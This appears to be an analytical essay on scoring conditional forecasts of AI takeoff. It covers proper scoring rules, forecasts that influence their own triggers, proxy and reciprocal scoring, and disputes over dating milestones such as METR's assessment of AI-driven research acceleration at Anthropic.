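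The same split works if a forecaster gives a probability and a separate delay forecast for each possible start date. Kokotajlo, for example, could forecast shorter delays for later starts and be judged on the delay forecast for the actual start date.

The Brier score doesn't divide this way if the grader applies it to all three possible results together (no trigger, trigger with outcome, trigger without outcome). If the trigger never occurs, a forecaster who gives them 50%, 15% and 35% gets a penalty of 0.395, while one who gives them 50%, 25% and 25% gets 0.375. The second forecaster does better because of how they split the probability between the two results that depended on the trigger, although that split was never tested. The joint score is still proper, but the grader can't score the trigger first and add the outcome later. To allow that, the grader can give the trigger its own Brier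 score and add a second one for the outcome only if the trigger occurs, which keeps the total proper because each part is proper.

I would still publish the trigger and takeoff scores separately. Suppose one forecaster gives AC an 80% chance by mid-2030 and ASI a 10% chance within 12 months of AC, while another gives 50% and 30%. If AC arrives by mid-2030, the first forecaster's log score that day is 0.22 and the second's is 0.69, where lower is better. The gap reflects only a better forecast of coding automation, because the takeoff forecasts have not yet been scored.

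### Forecasts that nobody can test

If AI never reaches SC, the called-off rule gives a forecast of a 13-month takeoff no score, because there is no takeoff from SC to measure and any score would be made up. The drawback is that nobody will then learn whether the forecast was good. The record keeper can only leave the entry ungraded and look for evidence that can be graded in the meantime, such as forecasts of how much AI is already speeding up AI research.

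In practice, forecasters can exaggerate with little expected penalty when the trigger is unlikely. Someone who believes 30% but announces 90% adds 0.36 × P(A) to their expected Brier penalty. If the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring, that adds 0.18. If it has a 1% chance, it adds only 0.0036. Honesty still earns a better expected score under the called-off rule, but the difference is then so small that a forecaster may care more about the attention a dramatic forecast can attract.

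Asking forecasters for the trigger's probability lets readers see when a forecaster doesn't expect to be tested. A fair comparison also needs all the forecasters to answer the same questions, and the record should show how many of each person's forecasts have been scored. With Metaculus' conditional pairs, someone who answers both branches can expect a score on one of them, as long as the child question makes sense in both. "ASI before 2032" works in both, but "ASI within 12 months of AC" has no deadline if AC hasn't arrived.

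Each background assumption may be reasonable and may make a forecast clearer, but it also gives the forecaster another way to avoid being scored. If AC has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and there is then a 60% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI development during the window, a forecast that requires both has only a 30% chance of being scored.

### Forecasts that affect their own trigger

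The proof assumed that the forecaster's report can't change P(A), which may be false for a prominent takeoff forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 30% but publishes 60%, and the resulting alarm leads governments to restrict AI development, cutting the chance of AC by the deadline from 50% to 20%. The expected Brier penalty falls from 0.105 to 0.06, so exaggerating improves the forecaster's expected score.

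Awarding points instead of penalties reverses the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Suppose the award is 0.25 minus the Brier score, so an honest forecaster now wants the trigger to occur. If AC has a 50% chance of being reached, a forecaster who believes 30% and reports it expects 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 points. If falsely reporting a more reassuring 20% raised the chance of AC to 80%, the same forecaster would expect 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 points.

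Boeken and colleagues study forecasts that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a forecast of many infections always leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections, and a forecast of few leads them to do nothing, so neither forecast can come true. Two forecasts, one assuming distancing and the other assuming none, can both be right, provided the forecasts affect infections only through the officials' decision. Similarly, assuming no deliberate slowdown can remove the effect of a takeoff forecast that frightens governments into acting, but not the effect of one that makes companies race each other.

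Even when such a condition solves the problem of what to forecast, the scoring can reward a false forecast. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker has two options and takes whichever the forecaster rates as more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster sends the decision maker to the first option and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25, because even odds are hard to predict. A forecaster who falsely gives the first option 20% and honestly gives the second 25% sends the decision maker to the second and expects a penalty of only 0.19, and the lie goes undetected because nobody tries the first option.

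A forecaster can sometimes get a better score by lying about the condition that does occur. Suppose the options succeed 50% and 10% of the time, and the decision maker takes the second only if the forecaster gives it 20%. The lie adds 0.01 to the expected penalty on the second option, but the total is still only 0.10, compared with 0.25 on the first. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every ordinary scoring rule can be manipulated like this for *some* way in which forecasts influence events. Their theorem doesn't imply that proper rules fail whenever a forecast has influence. If moving from 30% to 40% has no real effect on when AC arrives, the original proof still holds in practice.

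Their first remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus based on a proper score. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster can't expect to gain by causing a worse decision. In the first example, suppose success is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). An honest forecaster can then expect to earn 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, while one who lies about the first option can expect 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The remedy requires a decision maker who acts on the forecast and a known minimum difference in value between the options. A government that commissions forecasts before approving a project might meet those requirements, but no single decision maker chooses whether AC arrives.

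The second remedy removes the advantage of steering events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Of the two parts of an expected Brier penalty, (p − q)² and q(1 − q), only the first measures the forecaster's error, and Boeken and colleagues estimate that part alone. If the same condition occurs n times and the outcome follows in a share s of them, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1).

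For a forecast of 30% and four successes in ten, the formula gives 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the average estimate equals the true squared error. The formula needs at least two cases under each condition, so it can't be used for the first takeoff.

An older method, from Chen and colleagues, divides the score by the probability that the condition would occur given the published forecast. This cancels the P(A) in the expected penalty, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing P(A). The method could in principle work for a single event, but the grader would have to know how likely AC was after the forecast came out, and forecasters disagree about that probability.

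Takeoff forecasters could more easily use an approach that Boeken and colleagues credit to Hudson, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Suppose a rival honestly reports q, and the record keeper scores only the difference between the two Brier penalties. A forecaster who reports p expects to do worse than the rival by P(A) × (p − q)². An honest forecaster reduces this expected loss to zero, and cannot lower it further by changing the chance of the trigger. The protection is weaker if the rival is wrong, because the better forecaster then gains from making the trigger more likely.

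## What can be graded before the trigger?

Before the trigger is reached, a grader can check the calendar dates a takeoff forecast implies, how AI progress so far compares with what the forecaster expected, whether the forecaster's probabilities fit together, and how close those probabilities are to other people's. These checks can expose a careless forecaster, but they don't belong in the takeoff score because they don't measure the delay after the trigger.

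### Implied calendar dates

Forecaster A gives ASI a 30% chance within 12 months of AC and a 60% chance within 36 months. These figures don't give a probability of ASI by any particular year unless A also forecasts when AC will arrive. Suppose A gives AC a 20% chance of arriving at the start of 2027, a 30% chance at the start of 2028, and a 50% chance after 2028 or never. Together, A's forecasts then imply a probability of ASI by the end of 2028.

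If AC arrives at the start of 2028, ASI has 12 months to follow, and A has given that 30%. If AC arrives at the start of 2027, ASI has 24 months, for which A has given no figure. The grader can fill the gap by assuming a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of ASI arriving in the next month, if it hasn't arrived yet, stays the same between the two stated points. The chance that ASI is still missing falls from 70% at month 12 to 40% at month 36. With a constant hazard it falls by the same proportion in each of those two years, so at month 24 it is √(0.70 × 0.40), or 53%. That leaves a 47% chance that ASI has arrived. (A straight line between the two points would give 45%, so the choice hardly matters here.) The implied forecast is

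0.20 × 0.47 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.18.

The sceptic B gives 10% and 35% for the same two windows. If B agrees with A about when AC will arrive, these forecasts imply only 8%.

| Forecaster | ASI within 24 months of AC | Implied chance of ASI by the end of 2028 | Brier, if ASI comes by then | Brier, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| B | 24% | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The grader can record the result at the end of 2028 even if nobody ever agrees on when AC arrived. This is an advantage when the trigger occurs inside a company.

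The drawback is that a miss doesn't show which half of the forecast was wrong. If 2028 ends without ASI, B scores slightly better than A. But on A's figures, there is then a 61% chance that AC had not arrived by the start of 2028, and only a 39% chance that it had and takeoff was taking longer. A third forecaster might share A's view of takeoff but give AC an 8% chance of arriving by the start of 2027 and 14% by the start of 2028. That forecast also implies an 8% chance of ASI by the end of 2028, so it scores nearly the same as B's while disagreeing with it about both AC and takeoff. ASI arriving by the end of 2028 would be more informative, because if AC has not arrived before 2027, the time from AC to ASI would have to be less than two years.

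Some forecasters think the delay depends on the start date, and for them the grader should use a separate delay forecast for each start date. If A gave ASI a 45% chance of arriving within 12 months of a 2028 start, instead of 30%, the implied figure would rise from 18% to 23%. This figure also rests partly on the grader's guesses, so it is only fair to ask A to confirm it before anyone scores it.

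### The pace of progress so far

The AI Futures Project has tried something more ambitious, which is to measure how fast reality is moving through the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each of the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it went half as fast. Some of the comparisons were these:

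| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
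| Uplift (how many times faster AI software research goes because of AI) | Already noticeable in early 2025 | About 17% of the predicted pace |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To stop these from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and their headline figure was 65%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

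The grade depended as much on which forecast curve was used for comparison as on which average was used. METR measures the longest coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. That length was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical curve from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

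*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier check by an outsider, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which put progress about a month behind schedule. But the scenario was less than six months old, so a one-month difference in when a prediction was due changes its measured pace considerably. A prediction that came true six months after publication has a pace of 83% if it was due after five months, but 67% if it was due after four. The check also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

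The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the rise came from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, rather than from faster progress. The forecasters' largest numerical miss was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. They also judged that one event in the scenario, China's consolidation of its AI companies, had not happened.

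The comparison changed again in November, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress to estimate that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure covers one quantity at one company, so 65%, 80% and "five months ahead" can't be read as a single trend.

#### Does the average mean anything?

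A critic objected that much of the February figure reflected benchmark scores and data centers, while uplift, the part most relevant to takeoff, was at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that uplift, unlike the other measures, was an educated guess, and that its grade was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of where it started. For example, if they had predicted a rise from 1.20 to 1.40 and now think the true rise was from 1.03 to 1.23, uplift would have grown as fast as they predicted. But measured from the old starting point, it would have covered only 0.03 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 15%. Kokotajlo also defended including revenue, which shows how useful AI is in practice and was by then ahead of the scenario.

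The reply is fair about the speed of growth, but a lower starting level is still a forecasting error. The average is also hard to interpret, because a company's valuation and its research speed can diverge for years. A grader would do better to publish a separate score for each category so that readers can ignore the ones they think irrelevant.

A forecast can score very differently on different measures in the same month. Eleven days after the November update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's curve for task length with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their AI completes 80% of the time. The scenario's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The update and Naam's comparison could both be right. AI might speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks for people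 who plan the work, yet still fail at most long tasks when left alone. If so, Naam's figures weaken the scenario's account of how automation would happen more than its estimate of how much AI would help.

#### Why pace says little about the delay

*AI 2027* put its takeoff in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation stretches the takeoff itself from one year to two, which assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 would also slow it once AI does the research. Kokotajlo didn't believe this, and at the time expected coding automation in 2029, later than in the stretched scenario, but a takeoff of only about a year.

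The length of takeoff depends heavily on r, which sets how much faster each improvement comes than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of the AI's research ability takes three months. If r is 4, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case, each doubling takes 59% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about seven months. If r is 1.2, which is Davidson's estimate, each takes 89% as long, and ten take about 19 months. Both estimates come from much the same history of AI progress, so another year of benchmark scores is unlikely to show which is closer.

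Evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is more relevant, because the same process would drive takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But forecasters of fast and slow takeoffs disagree about whether it will compound. Forecasts based on this evidence are also sensitive to small differences, a problem that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns about for any attempt to predict an exponential. Lifland and colleagues got a median date of February 2027 for SAR when they kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

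One way to decide how much such evidence should count is to ask forecasters beforehand how likely they think it would be under a fast takeoff and under a slow one. Suppose a forecaster gives ASI within 12 months a 30% chance, and considers a 1.7-fold acceleration by some date twice as likely if takeoff will be that fast as if it won't. If the acceleration happens, the forecaster should raise the 30% to 46%. If they consider some other result equally likely either way, as they might for a company's valuation, that result shouldn't change their forecast.

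The AI Futures Project reported one such result that counted against its own model. Less than three months before the November update, the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. If the acceleration really was that large, the forecast earns a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But the outcome is only an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic had been just 1.3 times its historical rate, in which case the event didn't happen and the forecast scored well.

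### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2030, and gives ASI a 30% chance of following within 12 months if it does, the chance of both must be 15%. If the forecaster publishes 25% instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and a grader can show this before AC arrives. A grader can also check that the forecaster doesn't rate ASI within 12 months of AC as more likely than ASI within 36 months, or publish 30% for ASI by the end of 2028 when their other figures imply 18%.

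Nobody's probabilities agree perfectly, so a grader needs to know how large a mismatch matters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a forecaster gives two probabilities, u and v, for what is logically the same event, the guaranteed profit is

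−2 ln[√(uv) + √((1 − u)(1 − v))].

The forecaster above has in effect given the same event probabilities of both 15% and 25%, which a trader could exploit for a profit of 0.016. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. That threshold is roughly the profit a trader could make from someone who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. If the forecaster had published 20% for both together instead of 25%, the profit would have been 0.004 and they would have passed.

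Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate, using eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles, all since resolved. They then built sets of logically related questions and asked the models each question separately. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 no correlation.

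| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger × conditional = both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three linked events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that did best are the ones takeoff forecasts need. The version with three linked events has the same form as Kokotajlo and Lifland's chain from SC to SAR to SIAR to ASI. Failures were common. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the check in the first row on 41% of the forecasting-site sets and 66% of the news sets.

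The correlations come from a small group of models, and some of the effect may be that better models are better at everything, so the 0.92 figure may not apply to human forecasters of superintelligence. Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting a model's answers to make them consistent. This improved consistency on the checks they corrected for, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy, or even consistency on other checks. A forecaster who knows about the test can pass it by adjusting their probabilities to be consistent before publishing.

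We also can't use coherence to choose between A and B, because both can publish consistent numbers and still disagree threefold about the first 12 months. Checking coherence is most useful for finding forecasts that need clarifying before the trigger, such as *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast, which implies two different probabilities for a 12-month window.

### Scores against other people's forecasts

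If the outcome is years away, a grader can use a stand-in for it. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the 1 or 0 in the Brier score with another estimate of the probability, such as an average of many people's forecasts. Call the stand-in x. A forecaster who reports p gets a penalty of (p − x)². If x is equal on average to the true probability q, the expected penalty is

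(p − q)² + the variance of x.

The forecaster can't change the variance, so reporting q is best. The rule is proper only if the stand-in, x, is right on average. If x tends to be 20 points too high, the best report is also 20 points too high.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on 98 questions and 426 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics. They compared pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. In place of actual outcomes, they used the crowd's mean forecast m, pushed towards 0 or 1 with the formula m² / (m² + (1 − m)²) because a crowd's average tends to be too cautious. With 30 questions, they estimate that scoring against this stand-in picked the better forecaster of a pair 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scoring against actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the stand-in did slightly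 better than actual outcomes, because a single yes or no is a noisy signal.

That last result makes the method appealing for takeoff forecasts, where a grader may never have more than a few questions. *The forecasting proficiency test* recommends proxy scoring for a similar reason: it can take around 100 resolved questions to tell skill from luck. The tournament crowd was good at forecasting world politics, but nobody knows whether any crowd is good at forecasting takeoff.

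The formula can favor one forecaster over another without any evidence about AI. Suppose A and B are the whole crowd, and their mean forecast is 20% for ASI within 12 months of AC. Scored against that mean, they tie at 0.01. The formula turns the 20% into 6%, which changes A's score to 0.058 and B's to 0.002, so B, with the lower score, wins by a wide margin.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) goes further and asks forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. It divides people with strong track records into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict them is to work out the right answer.

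In a test of a version of this approach, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters," people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. A third group knew that its prizes would be random. The figures below are median errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

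| What earned a prize | Error of the central estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting reality for the central estimate, but a little worse for the whole range. The result for the range matters more for takeoff, because forecasters disagree as much about the chance of a very long or very short delay as about the median. The participants were also forecasting events a few weeks ahead, on subjects with plenty of data.

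Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under various policies. Most of those estimates could never resolve, because they concerned policies the government might not adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes such methods for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

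The danger is that people earn rewards for agreeing. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century, and who win only if they all give the same number. They can win by all answering 500 million after serious work, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. If the others know that one forecaster will do the serious work, they can no longer win with the lazy answers, provided everyone who does the work expects to reach the same number. Takeoff forecasters plainly don't expect that, since they have argued about r for years and still differ by a factor of three.

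Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has read something the other group hasn't scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams won't help with an AI company's internal results, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding and insiders may have promised not to share.

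Reciprocal scoring works worst for a well-informed dissenter. If B believes 10% but expects the other group's median to be 30%, B's best strategy is to report 30%, and the record loses the disagreement that a real takeoff would have tested. A record keeper can avoid this by asking for both B's own probability and B's prediction of the other group's median, and applying reciprocal scoring only to the prediction. B's own 10% then stays on record, unscored, until AC arrives.

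## When did the clock start, and who decides?

The clock on a takeoff forecast starts when someone judges that its trigger has occurred. Careful judges can disagree about that date by several months, which can turn a failed 12-month forecast into a successful one. To reduce this risk, a record keeper should name the judge, specify the exact test and decide how to handle doubt well before the trigger occurs.

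### Why AC and SC are hard to date

Both milestones occur inside AI companies, and no company is likely to run the trial that either definition describes, so a judge has to estimate its result. Because AI improves gradually, the answer may change from "clearly not" to "clearly yes" over a year without any single month standing out.

More precise wording doesn't necessarily make a trigger easier to date. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets a claimed fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It takes the claim to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present position and having no AI but technical staff who could work four hours for every hour that passed. That definition is clear, but nobody can look up the date when a company reached that point.

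The choice between SC and AC can also change the start date a lot. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, and 5% of its computing power can run 3,000 copies of its AI. Each copy codes five times as fast as a typical engineer but can't do the best coder's hardest work. Together, the copies would probably get more done than the engineers could without AI, so the company has reached AC. It is still far from SC, which would take 30,000 copies, each 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

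Even the two ways of stating AC can conflict. If the AI needed 20% of the computing power to match the engineers, instead of the 5% allowed, the company might still rather keep the AI than the engineers. The AI would then meet the informal definition but not the exact one.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Nobody has yet had to decide when AC was reached in order to score a forecast, but a similar dispute has arisen over a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet that threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before.

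Under the policy, that doubling is relative to both the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would expect without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that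 METR neither requested nor received access to try the models.

METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the evidence it could publish came from an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |
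| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The interval in the second row understates the full uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. All the index figures are also based on well-specified tasks, so they may be weak evidence about open-ended research.

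METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

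#### Was it crossed in July, or in November, or not yet?

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

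On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's conditions: progress had roughly doubled, and automation was probably the main reason it was still so fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which supports the further condition that the acceleration should continue to grow.

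Cotra's case is strongest on AI's share, since 80% is plainly "a substantial part," and weaker on the doubling. The policy requires twice the *fastest* earlier pace, but METR compares against an average over 19 months that may have included an unusually slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 1.2 times that average, doubling the average gives only 1.67 times the fastest pace.

The verdict on AI's share would also reverse if the test were reworded slightly to require that AI double progress by itself, because Lifland and colleagues interpret METR as showing that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

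Anthropic then announced on 10 November, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models," rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

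The words "or expect" make the threshold a poor trigger for a forecast, because the clock can start when a company's expectations change. They are sensible in a safety policy, which should take effect before the danger arrives. The prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Someone who had forecast an event "within 12 months of Anthropic's threshold" could now defend a start date of either 15 July or 10 November 2026, which gives two deadlines almost four months apart.

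### Has any company reached AC?

The public evidence doesn't show that any company has reached AC. The clearest denials are about harder milestones. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought but hasn't happened yet. AC could have been reached even if all of this is true, since an AI could replace the people who write code while people still decided which experiments to run.

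Lifland and colleagues come closest to addressing AC itself. One of their leading explanations for why METR's finding was unexpected under their model involves "near-AC" coding, which suggests they thought AC was close but had not arrived.

Public figures on code output don't show whether AC has been reached. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. AC only requires the AI to match what the engineers would do without it. If the figure is per person and each line is worth as much as before, the AI would meet that standard by producing an eighth of the present output with no engineers to direct it. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how far output would fall without the engineers, or whether the AI could do the work on 5% of the computing power. Forecasts that count from AC should therefore stay pending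 until a judge with access to such facts gives a date.

### What a dating error does to a score

Suppose ASI arrives in December 2028. One judge dates AC to October 2027, 14 months earlier, and another dates it to February 2028, 10 months earlier. Forecaster A put the chance of ASI within 12 months of AC at 30%, and the sceptic B put it at 10%.

| Start date | Delay | ASI within 12 months? | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
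|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 14 months | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| February 2028 | 10 months | Yes | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average, if equally likely | | | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The judges disagree only about when AC arrived, but B wins if the first date is used and A wins if the second is. If the record keeper thinks the two dates are equally likely, the fair score for each forecaster is the average over both dates, which is 0.29 for A.

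Averaging the scores for the possible start dates keeps the rule proper. If the record keeper instead chose the date by tossing a coin and then scored the forecast as usual, the coin would only add uncertainty about whether ASI will fall inside the window. The forecaster can't influence the coin, so the best report would still be the probability that it will. The average equals the expected score under that coin toss, so the same report is best.

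This works only if the probabilities of the dates don't depend on the forecast. Suppose a friendly judge always picks whichever date gives the forecaster the better score. Someone who said 0% would get the October date, someone who said 100% would get the February date, and both would get a perfect score of zero. A's 30% would score 0.09, so the two most extreme forecasts would beat it. A judge should set the date without seeing the forecasts, or at least commit in advance to a method that doesn't use them.

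Averaging can't correct a judge who is consistently wrong. If the judge tends to date AC too late, delays will look too short, and forecasters who notice this will score best by raising their probabilities for short windows.

Many dating errors have no effect on the score. The October date puts the deadline in October 2028 and the February date puts it in February 2029, so the judges' disagreement matters only if ASI arrives between those deadlines. On the 36-month forecast, December 2028 is inside the window under either date, so A's 60% scores 0.16.

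### Ways to settle the date

For a trigger like AC, the most promising remedy is a named judge with access to the company. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is possible. METR took no payment, controlled its own methods and could publish its main conclusions even where Anthropic redacted the evidence. A start date is short enough that a judge could publish it on the same terms.

The arrangement still depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, which could refuse requests and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's team also disagreed about the doubling, so a panel needs a rule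 for disagreements, such as taking the median of its members' dates.

#### A more testable definition

A judge also needs a question that evidence can answer. Ryan Greenblatt supplied one for a vague prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that matched or exceeded those of Nobel laureates in most fields. Greenblatt replaced the comparison with three things such an AI should be able to do:

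- advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant scientific fields, once it has enough context;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Employees of AI companies should find the first test fairly easy to judge. The other two could take longer to judge, and outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its strongest models internal.

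The tests are much easier to apply than a comparison with Nobel laureates, and the July date removes any argument about when "early 2027" ends. But the tests are better at showing that the prediction failed than at dating a success, because Greenblatt doesn't say what to conclude if AI passes one and narrowly fails another. A triggered forecast needs a test that is good at dating a success, since that is when its clock starts. For AC, the record could specify a sample of real coding projects, a limit on computing power and the share of projects the AI must complete without engineers. The forecasters should approve the test before anyone uses it. Greenblatt recognized this by inviting corrections from the people who made the prediction.

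#### A public proxy

A record keeper without inside access to a company could start the clock at a public event, such as an announcement that AI writes nearly all the company's code. That date would be easy to establish but might have little to do with AC. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's employees once reported a speedup of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

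Staff surveys can also be unreliable. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In October, staff estimated in informal polls that they worked about 12 times faster with the best internal model, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before.

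The two October figures could both be right. Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. If computing power for experiments matters equally, their labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. If the clock started when staff said they were twice as productive, it would start far too early for a forecast about a doubling of progress.

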